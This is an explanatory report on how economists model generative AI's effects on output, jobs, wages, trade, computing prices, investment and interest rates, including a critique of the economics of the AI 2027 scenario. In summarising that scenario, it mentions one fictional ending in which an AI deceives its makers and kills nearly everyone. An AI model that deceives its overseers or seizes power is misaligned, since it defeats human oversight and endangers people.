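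The modeller next chooses the closure, which determines what can adjust, and the shock, which is the change the scenario assumes. A computer then solves for prices and wages at which each industry's price equals its costs, producers sell everything they make, and employers want exactly as many workers in each occupation as are available under the closure. Lennox and Dixon's software applies the shock in small steps and updates every price and quantity at each step. Finally, the modeller repeats the exercise with other parameter values to see which results change.

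### How a saving reaches other prices

A small example shows why the table matters. Suppose an economy has two industries, office services and everything else. Office firms spend 10 percent of their revenue on the other industry's output, such as buildings, and pay the rest to workers. Other firms spend 15 percent of their revenue on office services, such as accounting, and pay the rest to workers. All prices and wages start at 1. Households spend 10 on office services and 90 on everything else.

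AI then cuts the labour in a unit of office services from 0.9 to 0.7. If wages stay the same,

price of office services = 0.7 + 0.10 × price of everything else

price of everything else = 0.85 + 0.15 × price of office services

The solution gives a price of 0.797 for office services and 0.970 for everything else. What households used to buy for 100 now costs 95.23, a saving of 4.77. Only 2.03 of this comes from the office services that households buy themselves. The other 2.74 comes from lower prices for things like bread, cars and haircuts, whose producers also buy office services such as accounting.

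Office firms' original sales, including those to other firms, were 23.86, and 20 percent of that gives the same total, 4.77. This shortcut, known as Hulten's theorem, holds for small changes in technology. It makes estimates of AI's effect easy to compute but very sensitive to the assumed saving. As Lennox and Dixon note, the economist Daron Acemoglu used it to estimate that generative AI would raise productivity by 0.66 percent over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got about ten times as much from a more optimistic reading of the evidence.

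Office services are now 18 percent cheaper relative to everything else, so with an elasticity of 0.9, households buy about 19 percent more of them relative to other things. Households can also buy about 5 percent more overall. A CGE model would then adjust wages in each occupation, which would change every industry's costs again.

### Generative AI in Australia

Lennox and Dixon's model has 45 industries and 97 occupations. They compare Australia with and without generative AI after the economy has fully adjusted, which they assume takes about two decades. Each occupation consists of many tasks. A firm can give a task to a worker, to a worker who uses AI, or to equipment that uses AI, and it chooses the cheapest option. To use AI, firms pay for computer services, telecommunications, electricity and imported machinery such as chips, so wider use of AI affects all of these markets.

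The government agency Jobs and Skills Australia scored how far AI could assist with each occupation's tasks and how far it could do them alone. Averaged across workers, the scores are 64 percent for assistance and 38 percent for automation. But in the model's solution, firms automate only 9.1 percent of tasks, use AI to assist workers on 46.7 percent, and do the other 44.2 percent without AI.

The automation figure is low mainly because most tasks that AI could do alone are also tasks it could help a worker do, and each task can only be either automated or done by a worker with AI's help. Even if AI services cost nothing, the model's formula gives about 9 percent automation for an occupation with average scores. By this model's standards, multiplying jobs by the automation score would therefore overstate automation about fourfold.

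The automation scores are a weak point, though, because AI systems assigned them by reading task descriptions, and Lennox and Dixon acknowledge that nobody has systematically checked such scores against what firms later did. If AI agents came to need much less supervision, the scores would rise and machines would do more tasks.

In the main simulation, GDP rises by 29.8 percent. Here is where the gain comes from:

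| Source | Percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Productivity gains on tasks that use AI | 10.1 |
| More buildings, vehicles and other non-equipment capital | 12.3 |
| Equipment for newly automated tasks | 6.1 |
| More equipment for tasks that machines already did | 1.2 |
| More workers | 0 |

About two-thirds of the gain comes from extra capital, because the model's closure fixes the rate of return on capital. When AI makes capital more useful, firms add more of it until the return falls back to its original level, and households save as much as this requires. Investment rises from 34.5 to 40.7 percent of GDP, so consumption rises by only 16.2 percent. Lennox and Dixon concede that global saving may not increase enough. In that case the return on capital would have to rise, and output and wages would gain less, as they did in the Anthropic Institute's model when capital was scarce.

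The labour share falls from 60.0 to 52.4 percent. Because the economy is much larger, workers as a group would still earn roughly 12 percent more than without AI.

### Who gains and loses jobs

The next table divides the change in Australian jobs, in thousands, into two parts. The first is the change in the number of workers firms would need if their output stayed the same. The second is the number they need to produce the extra output.

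| Occupations | At unchanged output | From higher output | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | −949 | +992 | +42 |
| Professionals | −1,792 | +1,713 | −78 |
| Technicians and trades | −513 | +638 | +124 |
| Community and personal services | −228 | +224 | −4 |
| Clerical and administrative | −629 | +441 | −187 |
| Sales | −177 | +154 | −23 |
| Machinery operators and drivers | −259 | +334 | +75 |
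| Labourers | −133 | +185 | +52 |
| All | −4,684 | +4,684 | 0 |

In the first column, 4.7 million of Australia's 17.3 million workers are no longer needed, which resembles what a scenario might show if it ignored general equilibrium. Higher output then creates 4.7 million jobs. The two totals match only because this model, like the earlier one of public finances, assumes full employment, so the table is evidence only about which occupations would grow or shrink.

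Changes in employment range from a 22 percent fall to a 13 percent rise, depending on the occupation. These changes are moderate by Australian standards. In the decade to 2024, seven of the 97 occupations shrank by more than 15 percent and 21 grew by more than half. Real wages rise in almost every occupation, although keyboard operators' wages fall slightly. Changes within jobs are much larger, since work equivalent to about two-thirds of the present total switches to a different method.

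The industries that grow fastest are not always the ones that benefit most directly from AI. Fossil fuel mining expands by 61 percent, but productivity gains from AI contribute only 2.9 percentage points of that. Mining needs a lot of capital, which is available at an unchanged rate of return under the model's closure. Lennox and Dixon also assume that AI adoption abroad increases demand for Australian exports by 10 percent. Health care grows by only 15 percent, with 13.2 points coming from productivity gains, and it uses less labour than before.

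In the simulation, labour moves from health care, aged care and schools to mining, manufacturing and construction. This is hard to reconcile with scenarios in which displaced office workers all become carers. The shift happens partly because AI saves labour in care too, and partly because households save more and so spend less of their income on services.

### Which assumptions matter

The GDP gain ranges from 18.3 to 45.9 percent across Lennox and Dixon's sensitivity tests. The most influential assumption is how unevenly AI's benefits are spread across tasks. If more tasks have exceptionally large gains, GDP rises more than twice as much as when such tasks are rare.

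Firms automate only 4.9 percent of tasks when the same tasks are very well suited to both AI assistance and automation. When the overlap is weaker, they automate 12.5 percent, and the GDP gain is larger.

By contrast, raising the usual substitution elasticities from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the GDP gain by only 2.6 percentage points. Letting AI improve equipment that firms already use adds 1.3 points. The main patterns also hold under different assumptions about export demand in a shorter version of the study, *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia* (2026).

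The most important numbers have the least evidence behind them. Economists have many estimates of how firms substitute capital for labour, but they know little about how AI's gains vary across the thousands of tasks in an economy. An average time saving from a few experiments doesn't show this variation, because two sets of tasks can have the same average but very different numbers of tasks with exceptional savings.

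### Three elasticities that decide whose pay rises

Elasticities matter more for the distribution of pay than for GDP. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, show this with a model of the American labour market. Three of them determine how an occupation's wage changes relative to others:

- σ, the elasticity of input substitution, is how readily firms switch between workers and machines in the occupation. Here AI counts as a machine.
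- ψ, the elasticity of final demand, is how readily buyers switch to the occupation's output when it becomes cheaper.
- κ, the elasticity of worker mobility, is how readily people change occupation when relative pay changes.

In the simplest version of the model,

change in relative wage = (σ − ψ) ÷ (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative cost

with both changes in logarithms. Suppose AI makes the output of administrative work 10 percent cheaper relative to another occupation's.

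| σ | ψ | κ | Relative wage of administrative workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.34 | 2.9 | −2.0% |
| 2.1 | 1.34 | 4.7 | −1.4% |
| 2.1 | 1.34 | 1 | −3.7% |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | any | 0 |
| 2.1 | 3 | 2.9 | +2.4% |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 2.9 | +1.7% |

Pay in an occupation falls relative to pay in other occupations if it is easier to replace the workers than to sell more of their output, and rises if the reverse is true. How easily workers can change occupations affects only the size of the shift. When they can leave easily, the losses are spread across workers in other occupations as well.

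If AI easily replaces translators and demand for translation hardly responds to its price, translators' relative pay should fall, and it should fall most if they cannot move to other work. To be consistent, a scenario in which their relative pay does not fall needs either strong demand for translation or a reason why translators are hard to replace.

Carpena and Galle estimate mobility from changes in Americans' pay and occupations between 2000 and 2007. Older workers move much less easily. The mobility elasticity between routine and non-routine occupations is 1.4 for workers over 46 and 5.4 for those under 33, though the estimate for the younger group has a standard error above 2. The demand elasticity of 1.34 comes from earlier research.

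No direct estimates exist of the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers in each occupation, so Carpena and Galle assume values from 0.9 to 3. They place each occupation in this range according to whether people use Anthropic's Claude to hand over the occupation's tasks or to collaborate on them. This is a sensible way to rank occupations, but shifting the whole range up or down could move some of them from losing to gaining.

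Carpena and Galle base the size of the shock on an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group finished tasks 25.1 percent faster with GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than those of late 2026. They scale that gain by each occupation's exposure to AI. Real wages rise in all nine broad occupations, from 3.5 percent for scientific technicians to 4.8 percent for mechanics and transport workers. Administrative workers gain 3.6 percent.

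The two studies cover different countries and use different methods, but both put clerical workers near the bottom and many manual workers near the top. They are not fully independent, since both rely on scores that rate office tasks as the most exposed.

Wages rise everywhere partly because AI helps with nearly every occupation at once, which makes most products cheaper. When Carpena and Galle instead improve the machines in a single occupation that accounts for a tenth of spending, real wages in that occupation fall once σ reaches about 2. Programmers could therefore fare worse in a scenario where AI transforms only programming than in one where it transforms all office work.

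### The Baumol effect

Some services, such as haircuts, take about as much labour as they did decades ago. As other industries become more productive and wages rise, salons have to pay hairdressers more to keep them from taking other jobs, so haircuts become relatively expensive. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967. If people don't cut back much on services that become relatively expensive, a growing share of spending and jobs goes to industries where productivity grows slowly.

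This also limits growth. Suppose, in the earlier example of paperwork and care with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI keeps halving the labour needed per unit of paperwork while the labour needed per unit of care stays the same.

| Times the labour has halved | Care's share of spending | Real income | Gain from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | – |
| 1 | 58.6% | 137 | 37% |
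| 2 | 66.7% | 178 | 30% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 218 | 23% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 376 | 2.5% |

Real income can't exceed 400 however cheap paperwork becomes, because people still need care and all 100 workers are already providing nearly as much of it as they can. Office automation alone can therefore produce explosive growth only if people are very willing to substitute office products for everything else. Otherwise, AI must eventually improve the slow industries too for growth to be explosive.

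Lennox and Dixon find only a modest Baumol effect because AI's benefits are spread fairly evenly across Australian industries, nearly all of which employ people who do office tasks. The gains from the computing boom of the 1990s were more concentrated. In a scenario with capable robots, the gains would spread even further and the Baumol effect would be weaker.

### Countries that sell office work

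A national model assumes what foreigners buy, whereas a trade model calculates it. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) use a trade model to study AI at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in *Through the looking glass*. In their simulations, tasks move from workers to AI services, and AI also reduces trade costs. Their four scenarios differ in the extent to which less-prepared economies catch up with the leaders.

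By 2040, global GDP is 12 to 13 percent higher than it would be without these advances in AI, according to a summary on eTrade for all, a digital trade website. World trade is 34 to 37 percent higher. Trade in services that companies can deliver online grows most, by 42 percent, according to a WTO text on the website of WITA, an American trade association.

Much of the GDP gain probably comes from the productivity assumptions put into the model. WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) starts from Aghion and Bunel's productivity projections for the United States and varies them by occupation. Aghion and Bunel's lower estimate, 0.68 percent a year, compounds to about 11 percent over 15 years. Starting from Acemoglu's figure would presumably have produced a far smaller gain. The trade model is more informative about how the gain is divided between countries and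 industries than about its total size.

A 42 percent rise in online services would not guarantee more jobs in countries that do accounting, customer support or programming for foreign clients. A country whose exports of these services grew by 42 percent would still need fewer workers if AI cut the labour per unit by more than 30 percent. The 42 percent also includes sales of AI services, which may come mainly from other countries. Clients could also use AI to do the work in their own countries.

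If such exports did fall, the exporting country's currency would tend to weaken, which would make its other exports cheaper. The falling Indian rupee in the Citrini scenario is one such adjustment. A consistent version would include the factories and hotels that gain from the weaker rupee, as well as the higher cost of imports for Indian households.

The World Bank first applied its AI model to Poland, which has a large business services sector. Its *AI could boost Poland's economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) puts the GDP gain from AI at 1.3 to 12.1 percent, depending on how fast firms invest, how quickly workers adapt and what the government does. Business services are among the first industries affected, as firms automate routine tasks and move into more valuable work.

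The World Bank built the model by adapting MANAGE, a CGE framework that more than 50 countries use. Gmyrek's team at the International Labour Organization supplied scores for each occupation's exposure to AI, as he explains in *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI*. Unlike the Australian model, this one follows the economy over time. *The macroeconomic impacts of AI* (2026) describes how the model represents AI as a bundle of data, software and other intangible capital that firms have to pay for. Firms must therefore invest before AI can raise their productivity.

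Finance is among the industries with the largest gains in output, yet in one Polish scenario its employment is 24.8 percent below the baseline, according to the news channel TVP World. That scenario assumes that workers can change industries easily, and the shortfall across the whole economy is only 3,000 jobs by 2035. If workers can't move easily, the shortfall is 341,000 jobs, or about 2 percent of Polish employment. Predicting a boom in an industry is therefore not enough to predict its employment, and job losses in one industry are little guide to overall unemployment.

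The three GDP estimates are closer when expressed as annual gains: about 1.3 percent for Australia, 0.8 percent for the world and between 0.1 and 1.3 percent for Poland. All are far below the growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. They are based on firms gradually adopting AI for existing tasks, so they don't test whether faster growth is possible.

### How a different closure doubles the gain

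Carpena and Galle's results show how much a closure can matter. Their main model fixes employment and hours. In a second version, employers post more vacancies and people choose longer hours when pay rises. Wages and the AI shock are almost the same in both versions.

| Second version | Change |
|---|---|
| Hourly income | +4.26% |
| Hours per worker | +1.70% |
| Employment rate | +2.56% |
| Total labour income | +8.75% |

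If hours and employment were fixed, only the 4.26 percent would remain. The 8.75 percent includes extra work as well as better pay, so it does not measure the effect of AI on pay alone.

The doubling comes from elasticities taken from older research on the labour market. In the second version, each 1 percent rise in hourly income leads to about 0.4 percent more hours and 0.6 percent more employment. Any technology that raised hourly pay by 4.26 percent would have the same effect as AI.

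The employment figure is also doubtful. If all the new workers came from the unemployed, an unemployment rate of 4 percent would fall to about 1.5 percent. Since employment in this version follows pay, AI could raise unemployment only by lowering real wages. The model lets employment vary, but it can't represent an economy in which pay is stuck too high and employers lay people off.

### Where the models are weakest

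The evidence behind CGE models mostly comes from modest changes. Between 2000 and 2007, a worker who left a shrinking occupation could often find a similar one that was growing. Fan (2026) points out that automation and AI affect occupations with similar tasks at the same time. A bookkeeper who would once have moved into payroll or claims processing may find that those jobs are disappearing too. Past mobility would then overstate how easily workers can switch occupations, and pay in the affected occupations would fall further than the formula suggests.

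Lennox and Dixon's model compares two fully employed economies two decades apart. It does not model the years in between, so the same result could come after a smooth transition or a long slump.

The Australian model also has no new kinds of work or new products, so it leaves out jobs that might exist only because of AI, just as app developers exist only because of smartphones. The model also assumes that AI does not speed up research. Lennox and Dixon note that even a small increase in the rate of new ideas could compound until it outweighed everything they measure. These two omissions probably make the estimated gains too small. The model also leaves out a difficult transition, which makes the gains look too easy to achieve.

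The model also has no financial crises, because saving becomes investment without any risk that a lender fails. This matters especially for the Australian result, which requires investment to rise by about 6 percent of GDP and stay at that higher level. If firms borrowed much of that money and AI earned less than they expected, they could default, and banks might then stop lending to healthy firms as well. Testing a scenario about such a crash requires a model that includes debts and lenders.

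## Computing power, investment and interest rates in fast-growth scenarios

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, output grows by 15 percent a year, while in some other scenarios the economy doubles every year. Growth at either rate needs a huge amount of new equipment. Factories have to make the chips, power stations have to run them, and people have to invest money they could otherwise spend. If a scenario includes this growth but leaves the price of computing and the interest rate unchanged, it needs to explain why they stayed the same.

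### The economy in AI 2027

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 and comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any person at every mental task. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI deceives its makers and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down in time, and by 2029 some people have makeshift government jobs while others live on a generous basic income. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed to predict accurately and considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

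Many of the economic figures come from a supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Leading company's computing costs | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| World spending on AI data centres | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
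| World stock of AI chips (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Power for AI worldwide | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

Dean projects revenue by extending OpenAI's growth from $1 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024 and letting that growth slow gradually. The main story gives $35 billion for 2026 instead of Dean's $45 billion, and the lower figure fits better. When revenue triples every year, annualized revenue in December is about 1.7 times the year's total. A total of $35 billion therefore implies an annualized $59 billion by December, close to the $55 billion that the same group gives elsewhere. Dean's $45 billion implies $75 billion, but Dean puts the December rate at $50 billion.

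The power figures are more misleading. Dean expects AI to need 50 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2027, about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. But most power stations run well below capacity, while data centres run day and night. The country generates about 4.3 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 490 gigawatts, so data centres running near their peak would use about a tenth of that output. Demand on that scale would probably raise other customers' bills, but the scenario gives no electricity price.

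Here is how the story treats the other main adjustments:

| | In the story |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Turmoil for junior programmers in 2026, almost no hiring of programmers by July 2027, wider losses in 2028 |
| Wages | Very high for people who build the new factories, otherwise not given |
| Share prices | Up 30 percent in 2026; in one ending, the Dow Jones index passes one million in 2029 |
| Government | Job training and unemployment insurance in 2027, basic income later |
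| Chip prices | Still falling in 2027, but more slowly because companies compete for chips |
| Consumer prices | Scarce goods such as Manhattan penthouses move out of reach, but no figures |
| Saving | Wall Street invests trillions, from an unstated source |
| Interest rates | None given |

The story is mainly about security and the control of AI, so it would be unfair to expect a full set of national accounts. But its later events depend on an industrial boom, which depends on the items in the last few rows.

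### The record so far

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the group did not want these to dominate.

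The predictions about money and chips were fairly accurate. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and computing power was mostly on pace. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Research was further behind the scenario. AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed, mainly because the group had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

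The spending figures for 2026 are also close. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. The scenario's figures are $40 billion and $16 billion. Outside forecasts put OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, and OpenBrain has 6 in the scenario.

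This is a good forecasting record, but it is weak evidence for the explosion that follows, because revenue and spending would look much the same before an ordinary investment boom or a bust. The scenario differs from both in its acceleration of research, which was behind schedule in 2025.

### Can the robots arrive in time?

In *AI 2027*, America and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI directs the construction of factories. Displaced workers flock to them for "eye-popping salaries". These salaries are consistent with AI taking jobs. When AI makes cognitive work cheap and robots are scarce, human manual labor is valuable, for the same reason that physical work can gain in Kording and Marinescu's model.

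The wage boom should last longer than it does in the story. In the ending where the AI takes over, the zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and by late 2029 people realise they are obsolete. Even if robot production doubled every six months, there would be fewer than 40 million robots by the end of 2029. A robot running around the clock might replace four people who work 40 hours a week, so 40 million could replace 160 million people, roughly the American workforce. The world has more than three billion workers. Many of the new machines are specialised factory equipment, which could do far more than a humanoid robot, so the story is not impossible. But unless the machines are assumed to be that productive, employers would still be competing to hire people in 2030.

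The speed of growth raises a similar problem. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human one. One reference point in *AI 2027* is that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory can do this only because steelworks, mines, power stations and parts suppliers supply it, and they have to double too.

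In the Anthropic Institute's model, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output. By a rough calculation, if people invested all output and 5 percent of the capital wore out each year, the stock would grow by about 24 percent a year and double in about three years. For it to double in one year, still with no consumption, each dollar of capital would have to produce 2.6 times as much as it does now, or 5.2 times as much if people consumed half of output. The required increase is smaller in practice because houses are a large part of today's capital and robots don't need them. Superintelligent designers might achieve it, but in the scenario they would have to do so within about a year.

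### When computing costs more than the worker

In his reply to Citrini, Flight argued that rapid automation would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper. This compute-price brake starts from a simple comparison. A firm replaces a worker only if

chips needed to do the job × yearly rent per chip < yearly wage

Suppose that replacing one office worker takes one H100-equivalent running all year, that the wage is $80,000, and that firms want to replace 60 million workers. On Dean's figures for 2026, a chip costs $20,000, lasts about four years and draws 700 watts. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip and its power cost about $5,600 a year before any return to the chip's owner, so replacing a worker looks much cheaper than paying the wage.

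But there are only 40 million chips, so even if all of them were available for this work, firms could replace only 40 million of the 60 million workers. Firms would bid up the rent on chips to $80,000, at which point some would prefer to keep their staff. The brake then works as Flight described, and nearly all the gain goes to the owners of chips.

It does not work for long in this example. At a rent of $80,000 a year, a $20,000 chip pays for itself in about three months, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to make more. By the end of 2027 the stock is 100 million chips, more than enough to replace all 60 million workers. Competition then pushes the rent back towards the cost of owning a chip, which is now about $4,200 a year.

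Computing power therefore stops being a constraint if its supply grows faster than the demand for AI work. Dean expects shortages of memory, and of the packaging that joins it to the chip, to limit growth in chip production to 65 percent a year. After 2027, a shortage of silicon wafers would slow that growth to about 25 percent. Better algorithms also help, because halving the number of chips a program needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips available.

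High computing rents also protect jobs better than pay. Workers who fear replacement may accept lower wages, and if the wage falls to $30,000, the computing rent at which firms keep their staff also falls to $30,000. While people and AI compete for the same job, the wage can't stay above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker.

Chip prices in the last months of *AI 2027* are hard to explain. Dean projects that by the end of 2027 OpenBrain can run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed on 6 percent of its computing power, which is roughly a million H100-equivalents. Each chip then does the cognitive work of 50 people. If each person's work were worth $80,000 a year, a chip that costs $15,000 would produce $4 million of work a year.

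A shortage of chips for experiments holds back OpenBrain's research, so the company should be willing to pay almost anything for more. This holds even though the world's 100 million chips could do the thinking of five billion people, which could make the price of thinking collapse. Dean does allow for some competition for chips in 2027, by assuming that computing power per dollar improves by a factor of 1.2 instead of roughly 1.5. That makes chips 25 percent more expensive than they would have been on trend, which seems far too little. Long-term contracts could delay the price rise, and so could secrecy, since few people outside OpenBrain know what its AI can do. In a consistent version of the scenario, chip makers would probably take a large part of OpenBrain's profits.

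### Epoch AI's model of the loop

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model that connects computing, automation and investment. Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. The model works in a loop:

1. The economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The AI money pays for chips, chip factories and data centres, and for research into better hardware and software.
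2. Research makes each chip cheaper or more useful. The model combines the physical stock of computing with better algorithms to get "effective compute".
3. Some effective compute trains AI and the rest runs it. More of it lets AI do a larger share of tasks and provides more digital workers for those tasks.
4. Digital workers, people and capital produce output, part of which pays for the next round.

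Building too quickly is expensive, because crews, suppliers and sites are limited. The model represents this by adjustment costs on both computing and ordinary capital. A common textbook form of such costs is

cost of expansion = amount added + ½ × (amount added)² ÷ existing stock

If an economy already has 100 data centres, adding 20 at once costs as much as 22 would at normal prices, a premium of 10 percent. Adding 100 at once costs as much as 150 would, a premium of 50 percent. Because the premium rises with the amount built at once, adjustment costs spread a boom over several years, even when everyone knows it is worthwhile.

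*GATE* is a simulator that anyone can run with their own assumptions, so it doesn't produce a single forecast. Its general result is that growth can accelerate because automation raises output, which funds more automation. This feedback can be slowed by constraints including tasks that AI cannot yet do, limits on energy, and inputs in fixed supply, such as land. Uncertainty about whether AI will work should also reduce investment, an effect included in an optional part of the model.

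Even in a fast-growth model, the labour-market closure can also determine whether output grows at all, because it specifies what happens to displaced workers. *GATE* offers two extremes, in which they either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or never work again. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks, with capacity to spare, in an economy that needs every task in fixed proportion. If the displaced workers move, each remaining task has twice as many people, and output can double if there is enough capital. If they leave the workforce, each remaining task has only as many people as before, so output can't rise.

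Epoch AI acknowledges the model's limits. The model treats computing as the source of nearly all AI progress and leaves out the supply and quality of data. Its list of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of work appear. AI is the only source of productivity growth, and consumer demand is modeled simply.

*GATE*'s most important limit for testing scenarios is that it has no real markets for chips or loans. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest in order to maximise everyone's consumption. Nobody goes bankrupt, no chip maker uses its market power, and demand never falls short. So a scenario can match a *GATE* simulation and still fail because lenders would not finance it.

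### Does research speed itself up?

Predictions from models of AI and growth differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from how the models treat research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the simplest argument for an explosion. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. But good ideas also get harder to find, which counteracts this feedback.

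Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop. Better technology also raises output, and higher output pays for more research. They model many fields of research that help one another, but a version with one field has the same logic. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent. Growth keeps accelerating if

extra research from better technology + extra research from higher output > added difficulty of the next improvement

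with everything in percent. For example, suppose each 1 percent improvement makes the next one 1.2 percent harder, and better technology provides 1 percent more research. The first loop alone is too weak. If technology takes a year to double at first, the next doubling takes nearly 14 months and the one after that nearly 16. Now suppose higher output adds another 0.3 percent of research. The total is 1.3, which exceeds 1.2, and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to only 15 years, after which the equations give infinite technology. Economists call this point a singularity. In reality some physical limit would come first.

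The two cases differ less at first than they seem to. Even in the slower case, technology doubles about eight times in 15 years, so a scenario could have dramatic software progress without meeting the condition for an explosion.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated, so it is not a forecast of when a singularity will happen.

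In the Anthropic Institute's model, by contrast, AI has only a small effect on research. The gap between 15 percent growth and infinite growth comes from an assumption about how much AI's discoveries increase the amount of research that follows, not from rival schools of economics, since Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers. If the effect is small, AI raises output by doing existing tasks more cheaply, and the gains end once it has done them all, but if the effect outweighs the growing difficulty of research, each gain leads to further gains.

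Past data can help to settle whether the feedback loop is strong enough to produce explosive growth. According to Epoch AI, the conventional model implies that it is if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. But doubling the number of researchers may not double the research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and even a million AI researchers can't cut a one-year experiment to 30 seconds.

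*AI 2027* includes a similar limit. When OpenBrain has a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Later, when algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall AI progress is only about five times as fast, because the supply of chips grows at its usual rate.

### What interest rates should do

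The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose a way to check whether investors expect any of this. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that the prospect of very advanced AI should raise long-term interest rates whether it goes well or badly. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, saving is pointless. The standard formula is

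real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer having things sooner, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent when growth is 2 percent and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent. A 10 percent yearly risk of extinction would add about 10 percentage points to either rate.

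A ten-year bond covers the whole decade, so its yield should rise before the growth begins. Suppose there is some chance that consumption grows by 2 percent a year for five years and then by 30 percent a year for the next five. Otherwise it grows by 2 percent throughout. With the same impatience and θ, the yields are:

| Chance of fast growth | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
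| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.08 percent on 2 December 2026. If investors expect inflation to average 2.5 percent, the real yield is about 2.6 percent, far from the figures in the bottom rows. Bond investors evidently do not expect explosive growth with any confidence. But they could think it has a 10 percent chance, because that would add less than a percentage point to the yield. Ordinary news about deficits or oil can move yields by that much.

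The level of rates is also a poor guide because the formula, with the numbers above, would have been wrong by two or three percentage points for much of the 2010s. Real yields were close to zero then, although the economy was growing by about 2 percent a year. A large and lasting rise in yields would be more informative than any particular level. Yields did rise in 2026, but possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

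Investors may also be wrong. Someone sure of explosive growth could profit by borrowing long-term at today's rates, but such a bet can lose money for years before it pays off. Alternatively, people may want to save more because they expect AI to make extraordinary things available to buy later, such as another 50 years of life.

A more serious objection is that the formula treats the whole population as one household. If AI is going to make owners rich and office workers poor, the workers have good reason to save as much as they can while they still have jobs, and their saving pushes interest rates down.

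This objection makes the test less reliable as a measure of what markets expect, but it is a weaker defense of a scenario that leaves out interest rates. In the robot economy of *AI 2027*, a factory that can copy itself in a year earns a return of about 100 percent a year. Companies would pay very high interest rates to build more of them, and frightened workers could hardly save enough to meet the demand for loans. At an annual rate of 50 percent, $100 of profit five years away is worth about $13 today. The Dow could still pass one million if profits grew even faster than that, but an ordinary office block or a long-term government bond would lose most of its value, and the scenario includes no such losses.

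### Who is paying for the data centres

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is well above the $600 billion in Dean's forecast, although it includes some spending unrelated to AI. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 but little growth after that, with spending at only $1.2 trillion in 2030. In a scenario where growth explodes in 2028, investment would keep climbing steeply. Forecasts four years ahead are often little more than guesses, but these are consistent with the bond market.

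Technology companies' investment suggests more optimism. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. They model rare booms in productivity and calculate how large a boom would explain the investment planned through 2027. The method resembles the interest-rate test but uses investment instead of bond yields. It could overstate companies' expectations if some are investing mainly for fear of falling behind.

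The AI build-out already depends on borrowing as well as on past profits. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, equal to about two-fifths of the capital spending in Vanguard's figures. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

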